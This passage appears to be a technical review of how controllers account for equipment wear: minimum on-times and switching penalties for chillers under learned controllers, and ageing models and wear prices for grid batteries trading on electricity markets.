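### Limits that nobody thought to list

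The 83 constraints came from the researchers' earlier experience and many discussions with Trane and the facility managers. Luo and colleagues write that a manager could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a constraint, but that listing every constraint beforehand was very difficult. The managers had never needed such a list because Trane's rules always responded to the same conditions in the same way. But a controller that searches through 100,000 combinations every five minutes can find settings that no operator has ever tried.

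Most of the errors that Luo and colleagues describe were constraints that were too strict. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left the controller with no permitted settings, so it returned control of the plant to Trane's rules. At other times, the researchers noticed that the constraints prevented the learned controller from taking useful actions that were being taken under Trane's rules.

A missing limit on wear would be harder to notice, because the building would stay cool and the energy bill would fall, while the damage might take years to appear. Even then, the damage could look like ordinary ageing. Luo and colleagues note that chillers lose performance over months to years anyway, as dirt, scale and corrosion build up on their heat exchangers.

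The two-hour rule covered only the chillers, but the learned model also chose how many cooling towers and pumps to run, from one to three of each kind. Luo and colleagues don't publish the full list of constraints, so the pumps may have had their own limits. If they had none, nothing in the reward would have kept the controller from switching a pump every five minutes to save a little electricity.

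Someone reading the plant's records would probably notice a pump that switched every five minutes, but might not see a problem with cooling-tower fans that ran harder than before. Luo and colleagues noticed that the towers were working harder and present this as an improvement, which it was for energy use. They don't say whether it shortened the life of the fans.

Learned controllers can be quick to exploit omissions like these. In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) trained agents on simulated cooling plants and found that the agents soon exploited any physically impossible source of free cooling in the models. The researchers caught these errors by checking how much of the required cooling each controller failed to deliver. Counting each machine's starts and running hours could similarly expose unexpected wear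 without a preset limit.

### A reward for even wear that caused rapid switching

Some of the DeepMind researchers behind the Trane trials also tried to put wear into the reward, after seeing how learned controllers behaved in real buildings. Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a plant with two chillers that needed only one at a time. They wanted an agent to alternate between the chillers every few hours, so that both would wear evenly. Besides terms for energy, temperature and keeping exactly one chiller on, the reward included a balance score:

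h = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

where pᵢ is chiller i's share of the total running time so far and n is the number of chillers. The score is 0 if one chiller has done all the running and 1 if they have all run equally. At each five-minute step, the agent received 30h⁵ points.

If the agent runs the first chiller for four hours, it gets no balance points in that time. After another hour on the second chiller, the shares are 80% and 20%, so h is 0.72 and the agent gets about 6 points per step. If it alternates every five minutes instead, it gets close to the full 30 points almost from the start. An agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to switch the chillers on and off every five minutes, which caused far more wear, although the reward was meant to spread wear evenly.

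Wong and colleagues also tried penalising frequent switching, but the agents then struggled to learn any useful behaviour. Dividing the job between two agents worked. One chose which chillers to run, then handed control to the other, which adjusted the water temperatures for between five minutes and four hours. This pair ran each chiller for a few hours at a time and used 10% less energy than the agent that switched every five minutes, partly because each start uses extra electricity. The researchers preferred the pair even though it scored lower on the full reward, which they had set as the objective.

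ASHRAE (2021), an engineering society for heating and cooling, avoids this problem with a simple rule in its guidance on control sequences. The controller counts the running hours of parallel machines such as pumps and cooling towers. When the load requires another machine, the controller starts the idle one with the fewest hours, and when the load falls, it stops the running one with the most. It doesn't swap machines during operation just to even out the hours. In ASHRAE's example, one of three pumps runs alone for 51 hours and passes a waiting pump's total, but keeps running. The rule spreads running time without adding starts, although it treats fifty one-hour runs the same as one fifty-hour run.

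### Switching penalties and their results

In a more recent study, Zhao and colleagues trained an agent to minimise energy use alone. Each hour, it chose the condenser water temperature and whether to run one or two chillers, so a chiller could switch at most once an hour. In a simulated summer week, the agent used 165 kWh (1.3%) less than a well-tuned rule. That saving is worth about 43 Australian dollars at the middle electricity rate from the researchers' other tests. A few extra starts on a large chiller might cancel it, but the researchers don't report the number of starts.

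Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, include a penalty for frequent switching in the reward. Their agent controls four chillers that serve nine buildings at an Australian university. In a two-month evaluation, it used 66.5 MWh, 28% less than the 92.4 MWh used under the existing rules. They don't report starts, so readers can't tell whether the penalty worked. When demand was very low, the agent ran chillers below their minimum load more often than the rules did. According to ASHRAE's guidance, a chiller may cycle on and off at low load, so the agent's commands could understate how often a real machine starts.

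Boldocký and colleagues put a switching penalty in the objective and trained a neural network to control simulated plants with two or three chillers. The ranges below cover planning horizons of 15, 30 and 45 minutes.

| Plant | Controller | Energy in one week (MWh) | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chillers | Rules | 13.52 | 9 |
| Two chillers | Neural network | 12.16–12.39 | 12–15 |
| Three chillers | Rules | 17.53 | 22 |
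| Three chillers | Neural network | 15.57–15.96 | 28–30 |

The network saved 8–11% of the energy but switched more often than the rules, despite the penalty. Boldocký and colleagues attribute the saving mainly to the extra switching, along with lower pump power. The network also matched the required cooling less closely.

The penalty was probably too small to prevent many switches. The researchers tuned it by hand to 20 per switch. If the objective measures power in kilowatts, as their list of parameters does, each switch counts the same as drawing 20 kW for one three-minute step, or 1 kWh. A chiller that saves 42 kW would offset the penalties for its start and stop in about three minutes.

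The researchers needed another penalty to prevent rapid switching. For each chiller, the network produces a number that the software rounds to 0 for off or 1 for on. During training, these numbers tended to cluster around 0.5, where a slight change switches the chiller on or off, so the researchers penalised values near 0.5. Rapid switching returned when the weight on this penalty was too small, and training became unstable when it was too large. A rule that a chiller must stay on for an hour would hold regardless of how training went.

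### What a minimum on-time costs

Minimum on-times vary widely. A plant controller in the documentation of OpenModelica, an open-source simulation project, keeps each combination of machines running for at least 15 minutes. Chen, Shah and colleagues use 60 minutes for a cold-store compressor in *Holding the Cold* (2026), and Luo and colleagues' rule covers a two-hour period. The machines differ, so the times needn't agree, but neither group gives failure data to support its figure.

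Chen and colleagues show how much electricity a controller can waste if it doesn't plan around such a rule. They simulated a cold store with two compressors, using models fitted to a month of data from a real site. The more efficient compressor runs at full capacity all the time. The other has to stay on for an hour after each start, which may produce more cooling than the store needs. Both compressors are most efficient at full capacity, but running the second one at full power for the hour can make the goods colder than necessary, and colder rooms take in more heat from outside.

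After an hour, 55% of the stored cooling is left if 1% leaks away each minute, and less than 5% is left if 5% leaks away each minute. Running the second compressor at full power for the hour used 3.5% more electricity than a near-optimal plan at the lower leakage rate, and 25% more at the higher one. The near-optimal plan started the compressor at part load and raised it to full power towards the end of the hour. To find this plan, the software tracked how many more minutes the compressor had to run and how much cooling was in store. Chen and colleagues don't simulate the plant without the rule or report the number of starts, so their results don't show how much the rule increases electricity use or how many starts it prevents.

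A minimum on-time also applies to all starts alike, so it can prevent a useful start and still allow one that saves almost nothing. Suppose the two-chiller data-centre plant has a two-hour minimum on-time, and the load rises to 450 kW for half an hour before falling to 200 kW. Running the second chiller for that half hour would save 21 kWh. But it would then have to run for another hour and a half, wasting 36 kWh, so a controller with a good forecast wouldn't start it. If the load instead stays at 390 kW for two hours, the controller will start the second chiller even though this saves less than 3 kWh.

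If the wear from a start were valued at 10 kWh of electricity, and the controller subtracted that from the expected saving instead of following the rule, it would make the start that saves 21 kWh and skip the one that saves 3. But someone would have to know how much the wear from a start costs. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get people to name penalty values for breaking limits on sensor readings, which is one reason they used constraints instead.

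A price alone sets no upper limit on starts, so if the price is too low, the controller may wear out the chiller quickly. A two-hour rule allows at most 12 starts a day, or 4,380 a year, even if nobody knows what a start costs. This limit is loose compared with the number of starts in Boldocký and colleagues' three-chiller plant, where one chiller always stays on and each of the other two starts about once a day. A price could help the controller choose among the starts that the rule allows, while the rule would still prevent rapid cycling if the price were wrong.

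## Grid batteries that trade on electricity prices

Researchers have priced wear more thoroughly for grid batteries than for heat pumps or chillers, because laboratories have cycled battery cells until they wore out and manufacturers quote replacement prices.

Many grid batteries earn money from arbitrage, buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. If a controller maximises this income without counting wear, the battery life it uses up in a year can be worth more than the money it earns.

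### Why small price differences are enough

*Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets*, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues, assumes that a battery is 95% efficient in each direction. Its owner therefore has to buy 1.108 MWh for every megawatt-hour sold, which costs $33.24 at $30 per MWh. A controller whose objective contains only prices and losses will sell at any price above $33.24, unless it forecasts a higher one before it can recharge. If it sells at $35, it gains $1.76 per megawatt-hour sold.

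Suppose this trade uses the whole capacity of a 1 MWh battery that costs $200,000 to replace. The cycle would cause about $105 of wear, according to the ageing formula that Xu and colleagues use.

Xu and colleagues simulated such a controller on electricity prices from New England. It switched frequently between charging and discharging at full power, even when prices differed little. A controller has more opportunities for these barely profitable trades when prices change more often.

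### Ageing through use and ageing with time

Cycle ageing is the capacity a battery loses through charging and discharging. Xu and colleagues attribute it to cracks that grow in the battery's active materials, much as fatigue cracks grow in steel. Calendar ageing is the capacity lost over time, even in an unused battery. One important cause is a film that grows on an electrode and traps lithium that would otherwise carry charge.

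Both reduce the battery's state of health, which is its remaining capacity as a share of its original capacity. Owners commonly treat a battery as worn out when its state of health falls to 80%, in line with manufacturers' warranties, according to *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage* (Xia, Schiele and colleagues, 2026).

How fast a battery ages depends mainly on four stresses:

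- Cycle depth, the swing in state of charge over one cycle. Xu and colleagues cite a small cell that survives over 50,000 cycles at 10% depth but only 500 at full depth, so it delivers ten times as much energy over its life if the cycles are shallow.
- State of charge, the energy now in the battery as a share of what it can hold. A battery loses capacity faster when it rests nearly full.
- Current. Faster charging and discharging does more damage per cycle.
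- Temperature. Heat speeds up the chemical reactions behind calendar ageing.

*Assessing Modeling Fidelity for Long-Term Battery Energy Storage Planning* (Butt and Li, 2026) uses formulas fitted to a commercial lithium iron phosphate cell. The formulas predict that a cell at 25 °C loses 6.8% of its capacity in the first year if kept full and 4.3% if kept half full. Without any cycling, it would fall to 80% health in under nine years if kept full and in about 22 years if kept half full. This calendar loss is 25% higher over the same period at 35 °C. Cycling at a current that would empty the battery in an hour causes about 55% more cycle ageing than the same number of cycles at a tenth of that current.

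A battery used for arbitrage can lose capacity while it sits charged, waiting to sell. Reniers, Mulder and Howey (2020), in *Unlocking Extra Value from Grid Batteries Using Advanced Models*, estimate from laboratory data on another type of cell that an hour at full charge reduces capacity by 0.00042% and a full cycle reduces it by 0.0067%. At these rates, if a controller fills the battery at 3 a.m. and sells at 7 p.m., the sixteen hours of waiting age it about as much as the cycle does.

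### What a cycle costs

For cycle ageing, Xu and colleagues use a formula fitted to cells with a nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) electrode. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues still use it in 2026:

Φ(δ) = aδᵇ, with a = 5.24 × 10⁻⁴ and b = 2.03

where δ is the cycle depth, from 0 to 1, and Φ is the share of the battery's life that one cycle uses. At a depth of 0.8 it gives 0.000333, or a life of about 3,000 cycles, which is the rating of the battery Xu and colleagues simulate.

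To turn this into money, the designer multiplies Φ by the cost of a replacement. Khalilisenobari and Wu (2020), in *Impact of Battery Degradation on Market Participation of Utility-Scale Batteries*, assume $200,000 per MWh of capacity. For a 1 MWh battery, the formula then gives these costs:

| Cycle depth | Cycles until the battery wears out | Wear per cycle | Wear per MWh delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
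| 10% | 204,000 | $0.98 | $10 |
| 25% | 31,800 | $6.30 | $25 |
| 50% | 7,800 | $26 | $51 |
| 100% | 1,900 | $105 | $105 |

Because b is close to 2, wear per megawatt-hour is roughly proportional to cycle depth. One 50% cycle therefore does about twice the damage of two 25% cycles, which together deliver the same energy.

Suppose the battery can make $100 on each megawatt-hour it sells, after losses. A full cycle earns $100 but causes $105 of wear, so the owner loses $5. A half-depth cycle earns $50 and causes $26 of wear, which leaves $24. A controller that ignores wear would choose the full cycle, and one that charges a flat $105 per megawatt-hour for wear would not trade at all. The controller needs a wear price per megawatt-hour that rises with depth to find the profitable half-depth trade.

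A price of this kind also makes a short planning horizon less of a problem. The controller counts the cost of lost battery life on the day of the cycle, so a one-day plan can account for a replacement ten years away. This does not settle whether the full replacement cost is the right amount to charge.

### How an optimiser can use the formula

The formula needs rainflow counting to find cycle depths, and research since 2017 has produced several ways to fit that count into an optimiser.

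*A Convex Cycle-based Degradation Model for Battery Energy Storage Planning and Operation* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2017) proved that the total rainflow cost is convex if the cost of a single cycle is a convex function of its depth, as Φ is. Convexity means that averaging two charging schedules hour by hour produces a schedule that causes no more wear than the average of the two schedules' wear.

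For example, suppose one schedule charges a half-full battery to 100% and then discharges it back to 50%, while another discharges it to 0% and recharges it to 50% at the same times. Each schedule costs $26 in wear. Averaging the two cancels the movements, so the battery stays at 50% and the wear cost is zero.

The cost's convexity matters because, if the income side of the objective is also well behaved, a program that improves its schedule in small steps will approach the best schedule and can't get stuck at one that is only better than similar schedules. The slope of the cost jumps where two cycles meet, and there Shi and colleagues let the program use any value between the two cycles' slopes. Their method keeps the exact rainflow cost but needs many small steps. They tested it on a battery that follows a grid operator's signal, so their results don't show how much it gains in arbitrage.

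Xu and colleagues replaced the curve with a series of straight lines. They divided the battery's capacity into equal segments of depth and gave each one its own price per megawatt-hour. For J segments, a replacement cost R, a capacity E and a discharge efficiency η, the price of segment j is

cⱼ = (R / ηE) × J × [Φ(j/J) − Φ((j−1)/J)]

With four segments, the $200,000 battery and no losses, the prices are:

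| Depth segment | Wear per MWh discharged |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | $25 |
| 25–50% | $78 |
| 50–75% | $131 |
| 75–100% | $185 |

If the battery earns $100 per MWh, the controller uses the segments that cost $25 and $78 but not the other two. The battery therefore cycles to 50%, close to the 48% that the exact curve would give.

The optimiser treats each segment as a small battery with its own charge, and it fills and empties the cheapest available segment first. Take a full battery that discharges to 50%, recharges to 75% and then discharges to 25%:

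1. The first discharge empties the two cheapest segments and costs $26.
2. The recharge refills the cheapest segment. Xu and colleagues charge all wear to discharging, so this step is free.
3. The second discharge empties the cheapest segment again. The next one is still empty, so the battery then has to draw on the $131 segment. This discharge costs $39.

The total is $65. Rainflow counting identifies a 25% cycle inside a 75% cycle, and together they also cost $65. Two separate 50% discharges would cost only $51. The segments therefore record how deeply the battery had been discharged before the recharge, without explicitly counting cycles.

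Xu and colleagues proved that the total approaches the exact rainflow cost as the number of segments grows. Over a simulated year, the error was negligible with 16 segments. Standard optimisation software can solve the problem, although the optimiser in tests by Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues needed nearly ten seconds to plan one day for one home battery.

That planning time is the main reason to train a neural network on exact rainflow damage instead, as Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues did. To isolate the effect of the exact count, they also trained an identical network on the segment prices. On ten test days, the segment-price network's total cost was 8.1% above the conventional optimiser's, while the exact-damage network's was 1.7% above. The segment-price network cycled the battery too little, causing only $0.15 of wear but spending $2.33 more on electricity than the exact-damage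 network. The segment prices can't be the cause, because the conventional optimiser used them too and had the lowest total cost. The exact count seems to help the network learn, rather than correct a costly error in the approximation.

The network in that study fixes a whole day's schedule in advance. In a follow-up by Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and Hobbs (2026), *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch*, the network replans every hour from the battery's measured charge. Over seven days, its costs were 6.9% higher than those of a model predictive controller with segment prices, but it took 0.11 seconds per decision instead of 2.7. For a single battery with hourly decisions, 2.7 seconds is fast enough, so the extra speed is worth the higher cost only for large fleets or very slow computers.

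### What earlier comparisons found

Most comparisons of controllers that do and don't price wear date from 2017 to 2020. Xu and colleagues simulated a 12.5 MWh battery in New England throughout 2015. Replacing the battery would have cost $300,000 per MWh, or $3.75 million in total.

| Electricity prices | Price of wear | Income ($ thousand) | Wear ($ thousand) | Profit ($ thousand) | Expected battery life (years) |
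|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, set a day ahead | None | 139 | 914 | −775 | 2.9 |
| Hourly, set a day ahead | Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Hourly, set a day ahead | 16 segments | 21 | 11 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Every five minutes | None | 789 | 2,888 | −2,100 | 1.1 |
| Every five minutes | Flat | 304 | 81 | 223 | 8.2 |
| Every five minutes | 16 segments | 372 | 96 | 276 | 8.0 |

With five-minute prices, the controller that ignored wear earned more than twice as much as the one with 16 segments, but used up $3.66 of battery for every dollar of income. The flat price avoided most of this loss. The segments added another $54,000 a year by allowing shallow trades that the flat price ruled out. Some of the five-minute income came from payments for standing ready as reserve, which causes no cycle ageing. The controllers were also given all prices in advance, so a real battery would earn less.

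Khalilisenobari and Wu found a similar change in a simulated day on a test grid. When wear had no price, a 200 MWh battery used all its available capacity to buy at night and sell during the day. Once wear was priced, it bought and sold just 12 MWh. When it could also earn money by standing in reserve, it stopped trading energy. The result depends on how much prices vary, and they tested only one average summer day.

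*Impact of battery degradation on energy arbitrage revenue of grid-level energy storage* (Wankmüller, Thimmapuram and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much ageing reduces the value of a battery as an investment, using historical prices from MISO, a market in the central United States. Without ageing, a battery that could discharge in an hour had a net present value of $358 per kWh at an interest rate of 10%. Including ageing reduced this to between $194 and $314, which the paper describes as a revenue loss of 12–46%. The range reflects different ageing models and definitions of when a battery is worn out. The paper also finds that a penalty on cycling can raise the battery's lifetime profit.

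These studies calculated the wear with a model, but Reniers and colleagues measured it on real cells. They calculated trading schedules from 2014 Belgian electricity prices, then ran pairs of NMC cells through those schedules in a laboratory for about a year, measuring capacity each month.

| Schedule | Capacity lost in a year | Yearly income compared with the income-only schedule |
|---|---|---|
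| Maximise income only | 14% | – |
| Income minus a linear charge for use | 2.5% | about 20% lower |
| Income minus wear from a physics-based model | 1.7% | 6% lower |

The linear charge for wear depended on the energy moved and the maximum power. It greatly reduced the yearly capacity loss, but only by spreading the same number of cycles over more years. The cells still lost as much capacity per full cycle as cells run to maximise income alone.

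The physics-based model simulated the growth of the film on the electrode, which is faster at a high state of charge. Its schedule usually charged the cells only partway, at low power, and emptied them before they rested. After the same amount of cycling, these cells had lost about a quarter as much capacity as those on the linear schedule.

If each cell kept losing capacity at the same rate until it had lost 20%, the cell on the physics-based schedule would last 11.7 years and earn €129 per kWh of capacity. The cell on the linear schedule would last 8.2 years and earn €76, and the cell on the income-only schedule would last less than a year and a half and earn roughly €17.

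The better model accounts for only part of the gap between €76 and €129. Reniers and colleagues kept the cells on the linear schedule between 10% and 90% charge, a common precaution, while the physics-based schedule could use the full range when prices justified it. Some of its extra income came from this additional capacity. A controller can drop such a limit only if its model predicts the damage at high charge, so the effects of the better model and the wider range are hard to separate.

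### Six ways of counting ageing over a battery's life

In September 2026, Xia and colleagues compared six versions of a controller for a simulated 5 MWh lithium iron phosphate battery in Great Britain. Each version planned two days ahead, carried out the first day and planned again. The simulation ended when the battery fell to 80% health or after 20 years. All versions received the 2024 market data in advance. The battery could trade electricity and provide frequency response, a service the grid operator buys to correct small imbalances.

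One version ignored ageing and another limited daily cycling. The other four subtracted a cost for cycle ageing alone or both cycle and calendar ageing. They calculated this cost with either a single straight line or several line segments, which follow the ageing curve more closely.

| How the controller counts ageing | Lifetime revenue (£ million) | Years to 80% health | Revenue per year of use (£ thousand) |
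|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.02 | 13.8 | 291 |
| Daily cycle limit | 4.38 | 15.2 | 288 |
| Cycle ageing, straight line | 4.92 | over 20 | 246 |
| Cycle and calendar ageing, straight line | 4.60 | over 20 | 230 |
| Cycle ageing, several segments | 4.76 | 16.6 | 287 |
| Cycle and calendar ageing, several segments | 5.32 | 18.7 | 285 |

The best version earned 32% more in total than the one that ignored ageing because it lasted almost five years longer, though it earned 2% less in an average year of use. The comparison assumes that the owner doesn't replace a worn-out battery, so the version that ignored ageing earns nothing after year 13. An owner who did replace it would keep earning but would have to pay for a second battery.

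The battery whose controller applied a linear cost to both kinds of ageing was in the best condition after 20 years, at 82.4% health, but it earned 14% less than the highest-earning version. Xia and colleagues explain that the linear cost overstates ageing, so the controller passed up profitable trades. In the first year, it committed about 86% of the battery's capacity to a frequency service that moves little energy.

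More detail didn't always help either. Among the versions that counted only cycle ageing as a cost, the straight-line model earned £4.92 million and the more accurate segmented model £4.76 million. The straight-line model may have earned more because its overestimate of cycling costs partly made up for the missing calendar ageing. Xia and colleagues report a benefit of up to 16% from detailed modelling, but that compares the best version with the one that earned £4.60 million. The gain over the best straight-line version is 8%.

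The ranking also depends on how much the owner values future income. The version with the most detailed ageing charge ranked first until the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the owner marks down future income, reached 15.4%. At 19.9%, the version that ignored ageing ranked first, because the income it lost in the final years was worth so little.

### Where the ageing models go wrong

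Many controllers assign a wear cost only to charge and discharge cycles. Butt and Li show how far this can mislead an owner planning for 20 years. They simulated a 52 MWh lithium iron phosphate battery that works with solar panels to supply commercial buildings in Houston. They scheduled the battery to minimise operating costs without counting wear as a cost, then calculated the ageing afterwards.

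When the model included only cycle ageing, the battery still had about 89% of its capacity after 20 years and never needed replacing. In the model that also included calendar ageing, the owner had to replace it in years 9 and 18. The project's total cost rose from $72.2 million to $111.3 million, so the simpler model understated it by 35%. By year 9, calendar ageing had reduced capacity by 12.6 percentage points and cycling by 7.7.

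The battery did the equivalent of nearly one full cycle a day, but at very low power. A battery that cycled more often or at higher power would lose a larger share of its life to cycling, so leaving out calendar ageing would matter less.

The error came mainly from the missing mechanism and much less from using a simple formula. Butt and Li also tried a model that adds both kinds of ageing linearly. Its battery replacements fell in the same two years as the detailed model's, and its total cost was within 0.2%. They had set its two rates to match the detailed model in year 9, so only the second replacement tested the linear model.

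The straight-line model was less accurate between replacements. In the detailed model, a battery loses capacity quickly when new and more slowly later. Two years after the second replacement, the battery had 90.6% of its capacity left in the detailed model and 95.5% in the straight-line model. The straight-line model also underestimated the buildings' unmet demand by 32%, because it overestimated how much the ageing battery could store.

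The depth formula may also be wrong for the battery being controlled, because it comes from NMC cells. Xia and colleagues report that lithium iron phosphate already made up about 60% of Britain's lithium-ion grid batteries in 2022 and expect it to pass 70% by 2030. In the NMC formula, going from 40% to 80% depth halves the total energy a battery can deliver before cycling wears it out. In the formula that Butt and Li use for lithium iron phosphate, the same change reduces it by only about 11%. A controller that used the NMC formula to price wear on a lithium iron phosphate battery could reject deep trades that cause little more wear per unit of energy than shallow ones. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other types of cell.

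Simulations often can't expose such errors, because researchers score the controller with the same ageing model it uses for planning. Xu and colleagues measured wear with the formula behind their segment prices. Xia and colleagues ran each schedule through a more detailed battery simulator, but its ageing formulas have the same origin as the controller's. These tests show how much an owner loses by simplifying the model, but researchers need real batteries to find out whether the model is right. In Reniers and colleagues' experiment, the linear model's business case was off by 170%, and the physics-based model's by 13%.

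Even a year of measurements can miss the knee, the point late in a battery's life when capacity starts to fall much faster. Xia and colleagues note that engineers widely associate the 80% threshold with this point, and that safety risks rise beyond it. None of the formulas above includes a knee. Φ assigns the same value to a given cycle however old the battery is, and in Butt and Li's formulas capacity loss slows with age. Simulations avoid the problem by retiring the battery at 80%.

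If a hard-worked battery reached its knee at 88% instead, every cycle up to then would have cost more than the controller accounted for. The owner would not see this until the capacity began to drop. Reniers and colleagues' estimate of 11.7 years has the same risk, because it takes the 1.7% of capacity that the cells lost in one year and assumes they will keep losing it at that rate until they have lost 20%.

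## What to charge for lost battery life

Most of the battery controllers described so far price wear by multiplying the share of life that a cycle uses by the cost of a new battery. A better ageing formula improves the estimate of life used, but the cost figure can also be wrong.

Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues (2024), in *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*, illustrate the usual way to price lost capacity with a $1,000 battery that its owner retires at 80% of its original capacity. The battery has 20 percentage points of capacity to lose, so each point costs $50. They argue that this price often leads to poor control decisions, because the owner's real loss is the income that the lost capacity could have earned later.

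### An exact ageing model with the wrong price

Kumtepeli and colleagues simulated using a battery to trade on an intraday electricity market. Each day, the controller planned a week ahead in 15-minute steps and carried out the first day of the plan, until the battery fell to 80% health. The researchers simplified the ageing formulas so that the optimiser could use them exactly. The controller therefore predicted ageing perfectly, so errors in the ageing model could not affect the results.

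They then multiplied the usual price of wear by a factor λ and reran the whole simulation for many values of λ. Without interest, the battery earned the most over its life when λ was about 6, which would be $300 a point for the $1,000 battery. At an interest rate of 5%, the best value was about 3. The researchers say that a price that doesn't match the lost future income can reduce total profit by 30–50% compared with the best case.

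The best multiplier also depends on which kind of ageing it applies to. Income peaked at a multiplier of 10 when the researchers raised only the charge for calendar ageing, and at 16 when they raised only the charge for cycle ageing.

The result shows that a controller can wear out a battery too quickly even with a perfect model of ageing. These figures should not be used to price lost life in a real battery, because the researchers had one year of electricity prices and turned negative prices into positive ones of the same size to keep the optimisation simple.

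### Why future income can set the price

Suppose the owner of the $1,000 battery can run it in three ways:

| Use | Income per year | Points lost per year | Life (years) | Lifetime income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | $800 | 4 | 5 | $4,000 |
| Moderate | $600 | 2 | 10 | $6,000 |
| Gentle | $350 | 1.4 | 14.3 | $5,000 |

The battery has only 20 points to lose, so the best plan earns the most per point. Moderate use earns $300 per point, gentle use $250 and hard use $200.

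The controller subtracts a charge for wear from the income over its short horizon, rather than comparing whole lifetimes. At $50 a point, hard use leaves $600 a year, moderate use $500 and gentle use $280, so the controller runs the battery hard and the owner misses out on $2,000 over the battery's life. At $300 a point, hard use loses $400 a year, moderate use breaks even and gentle use loses $70, so the controller chooses moderate use.

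The same argument works for any set of steady plans. If a plan earns r dollars and uses q points a year, a battery with Q points to lose will last Q/q years and earn

R = Q × r/q

over its life. The best plan has the highest r/q. If the controller charges exactly that amount, c, for each point, then r − cq is zero for the best plan and negative for any worse one. The best charge is therefore c = R/Q, where R is the lifetime income under the best plan. The usual price is C/Q, where C is the cost of the battery. Dividing one by the other gives the best multiplier:

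λ = R/C

Kumtepeli and colleagues propose the same ratio, and their simulations are consistent with it. The best multiplier and the ratio of lifetime income to battery cost were both about 6 without interest and about 3 at 5% interest.

At this price, the wear charge cancels all the income in the controller's objective, but the owner still earns $6,000 from a $1,000 battery. Breaking even in the objective only means that saving the battery's life for another use would not earn the owner more.

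The multiplier can also be less than 1. In Xu and colleagues' New England simulation with five-minute prices, the battery with the 16-segment wear price earned about $3 million over its life, while a replacement would have cost $3.75 million. By this rule, the controller should have charged about 0.8 times the replacement price and used the battery slightly more.

### When replacement cost is the right price

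The argument for charging lost income assumes the owner never replaces the battery. Kumtepeli and colleagues stop counting income when the first battery wears out, as Xia and colleagues do in their comparison of six controllers.

If the owner can buy another battery for $1,000 at any time, using up a point costs $50, because it brings the next purchase closer without reducing later income. Over ten years, hard use earns $8,000 and wears out two batteries, leaving the owner with $6,000. Moderate use earns $6,000 and wears out one battery, leaving $5,000. A controller that charges $50 a point chooses hard use, which is now the better plan.

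The right price for the same battery is therefore $50 or $300 a point, depending on whether the owner can replace it at any time at a known cost.

Replacement cost and lost income differ most for the batteries most worth replacing. If a battery earns six times what it cost, the owner has a strong reason to buy another, and should then charge only the replacement cost. Charging six times that cost makes sense only if something prevents the purchase, such as a lack of money or compatible cells. If a battery earns less than it cost, the owner won't want to replace it, so the lost income is the right charge even when new batteries are available.

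For an owner who does plan to replace the battery, the relevant cost is the future cost of replacement. If new cells will cost $600 by then instead of $1,000, the price falls to $30 a point. If replacing the cells also takes the site out of service for three months, an owner who runs the battery hard loses another $200 of income, and the price rises to $40 a point.

### How interest changes the charge

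Interest lowers the charge because saving a point of battery life today brings in money only years later. Under moderate use, the $1,000 battery earns $600 a year for ten years. At 5% interest, that income is worth about $4,630 today instead of $6,000, so the ratio of income to cost falls from 6 to 4.6.

In Kumtepeli and colleagues' simulations, one plan was worth six times the battery's cost without interest, but no plan was worth more than about three times the cost at 5% interest. Discounting therefore cut the first plan's value by at least half. A steady income loses that much at 5% only if it lasts about 30 years, which suggests a very long battery life. If the owner closes the site after 20 years, some of the battery life that the controller saved will go unused.

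Because of interest, the charge should also rise as the battery ages, from about $180 a point towards $300. Saving one point while the battery is new lets the owner continue moderate use for another half-year after year ten. That half-year earns $300, which is worth only about $180 when the battery is new. A point saved just before the end of the battery's life earns the $300 within months, so it is worth almost the full amount.

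A fixed charge can't follow this rise. Kumtepeli and colleagues found that at higher interest rates, the best fixed multiplier no longer quite matched the ratio of income to cost, and they take this as support for a charge that varies over time. They build on earlier work by Collath and colleagues, who studied a battery in the German market and found a benefit from adjusting the ageing charge over the years to account for interest.

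Interest matters less when the owner replaces the battery regularly. Under hard use, losing one extra point brings every later purchase forward by three months. At 5% interest, this costs about $44 when the battery is new and $57 just before a replacement, so the usual $50 is within about $7 of the actual cost.

### Estimating the charge from recent income

The best charge for lost battery life depends on lifetime income, which itself depends on the charge because the charge affects how the controller runs the battery. Kumtepeli and colleagues get around this by estimating the charge while the battery is in use. After each day, they divide the income earned by the capacity lost. They then set the next charge to the average of these ratios over a recent period, such as the past year.

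The three-plan example shows why this can work. A controller that starts by charging $50 per point of battery life lost runs the battery hard and earns $200 per point. When it raises the charge to $200, moderate use becomes the best choice and earns $300 per point. At a charge of $300, moderate use is still the best choice, so the estimate stops changing.

In the simulation, the estimate reached a reasonable level within a week. The battery earned €1,528.9 per kWh of capacity over its life, compared with €1,529.3 for the best fixed multiplier. The multiplier declined slowly as the battery lost capacity, because a smaller battery earns less. Interest has the opposite effect on the charge.

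The method assumes that future income will resemble recent income and that ageing is slow and smooth. The test used one year of prices to represent the battery's whole life, which made the first assumption easy to meet. Kumtepeli and colleagues state both assumptions and say the idea needs further testing.

Yearly revenue for two-hour batteries recently dropped by nearly half in Texas, California and Britain, according to an S&P Global report cited by Holtorf and Shin (2026) in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*. As more batteries compete for the same price differences, those differences shrink.

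Suppose the $1,000 battery earned $300 per point last year but will earn only $150 per point in future. A controller that charges $300 will reject a trade that earns $200 per point and save the battery life for trades that earn $150. The average of past earnings will eventually come down, but the charge will stay too high as long as income keeps falling. If prices become more volatile instead, the charge will be too low, and the controller will use up battery life that would have earned more later.

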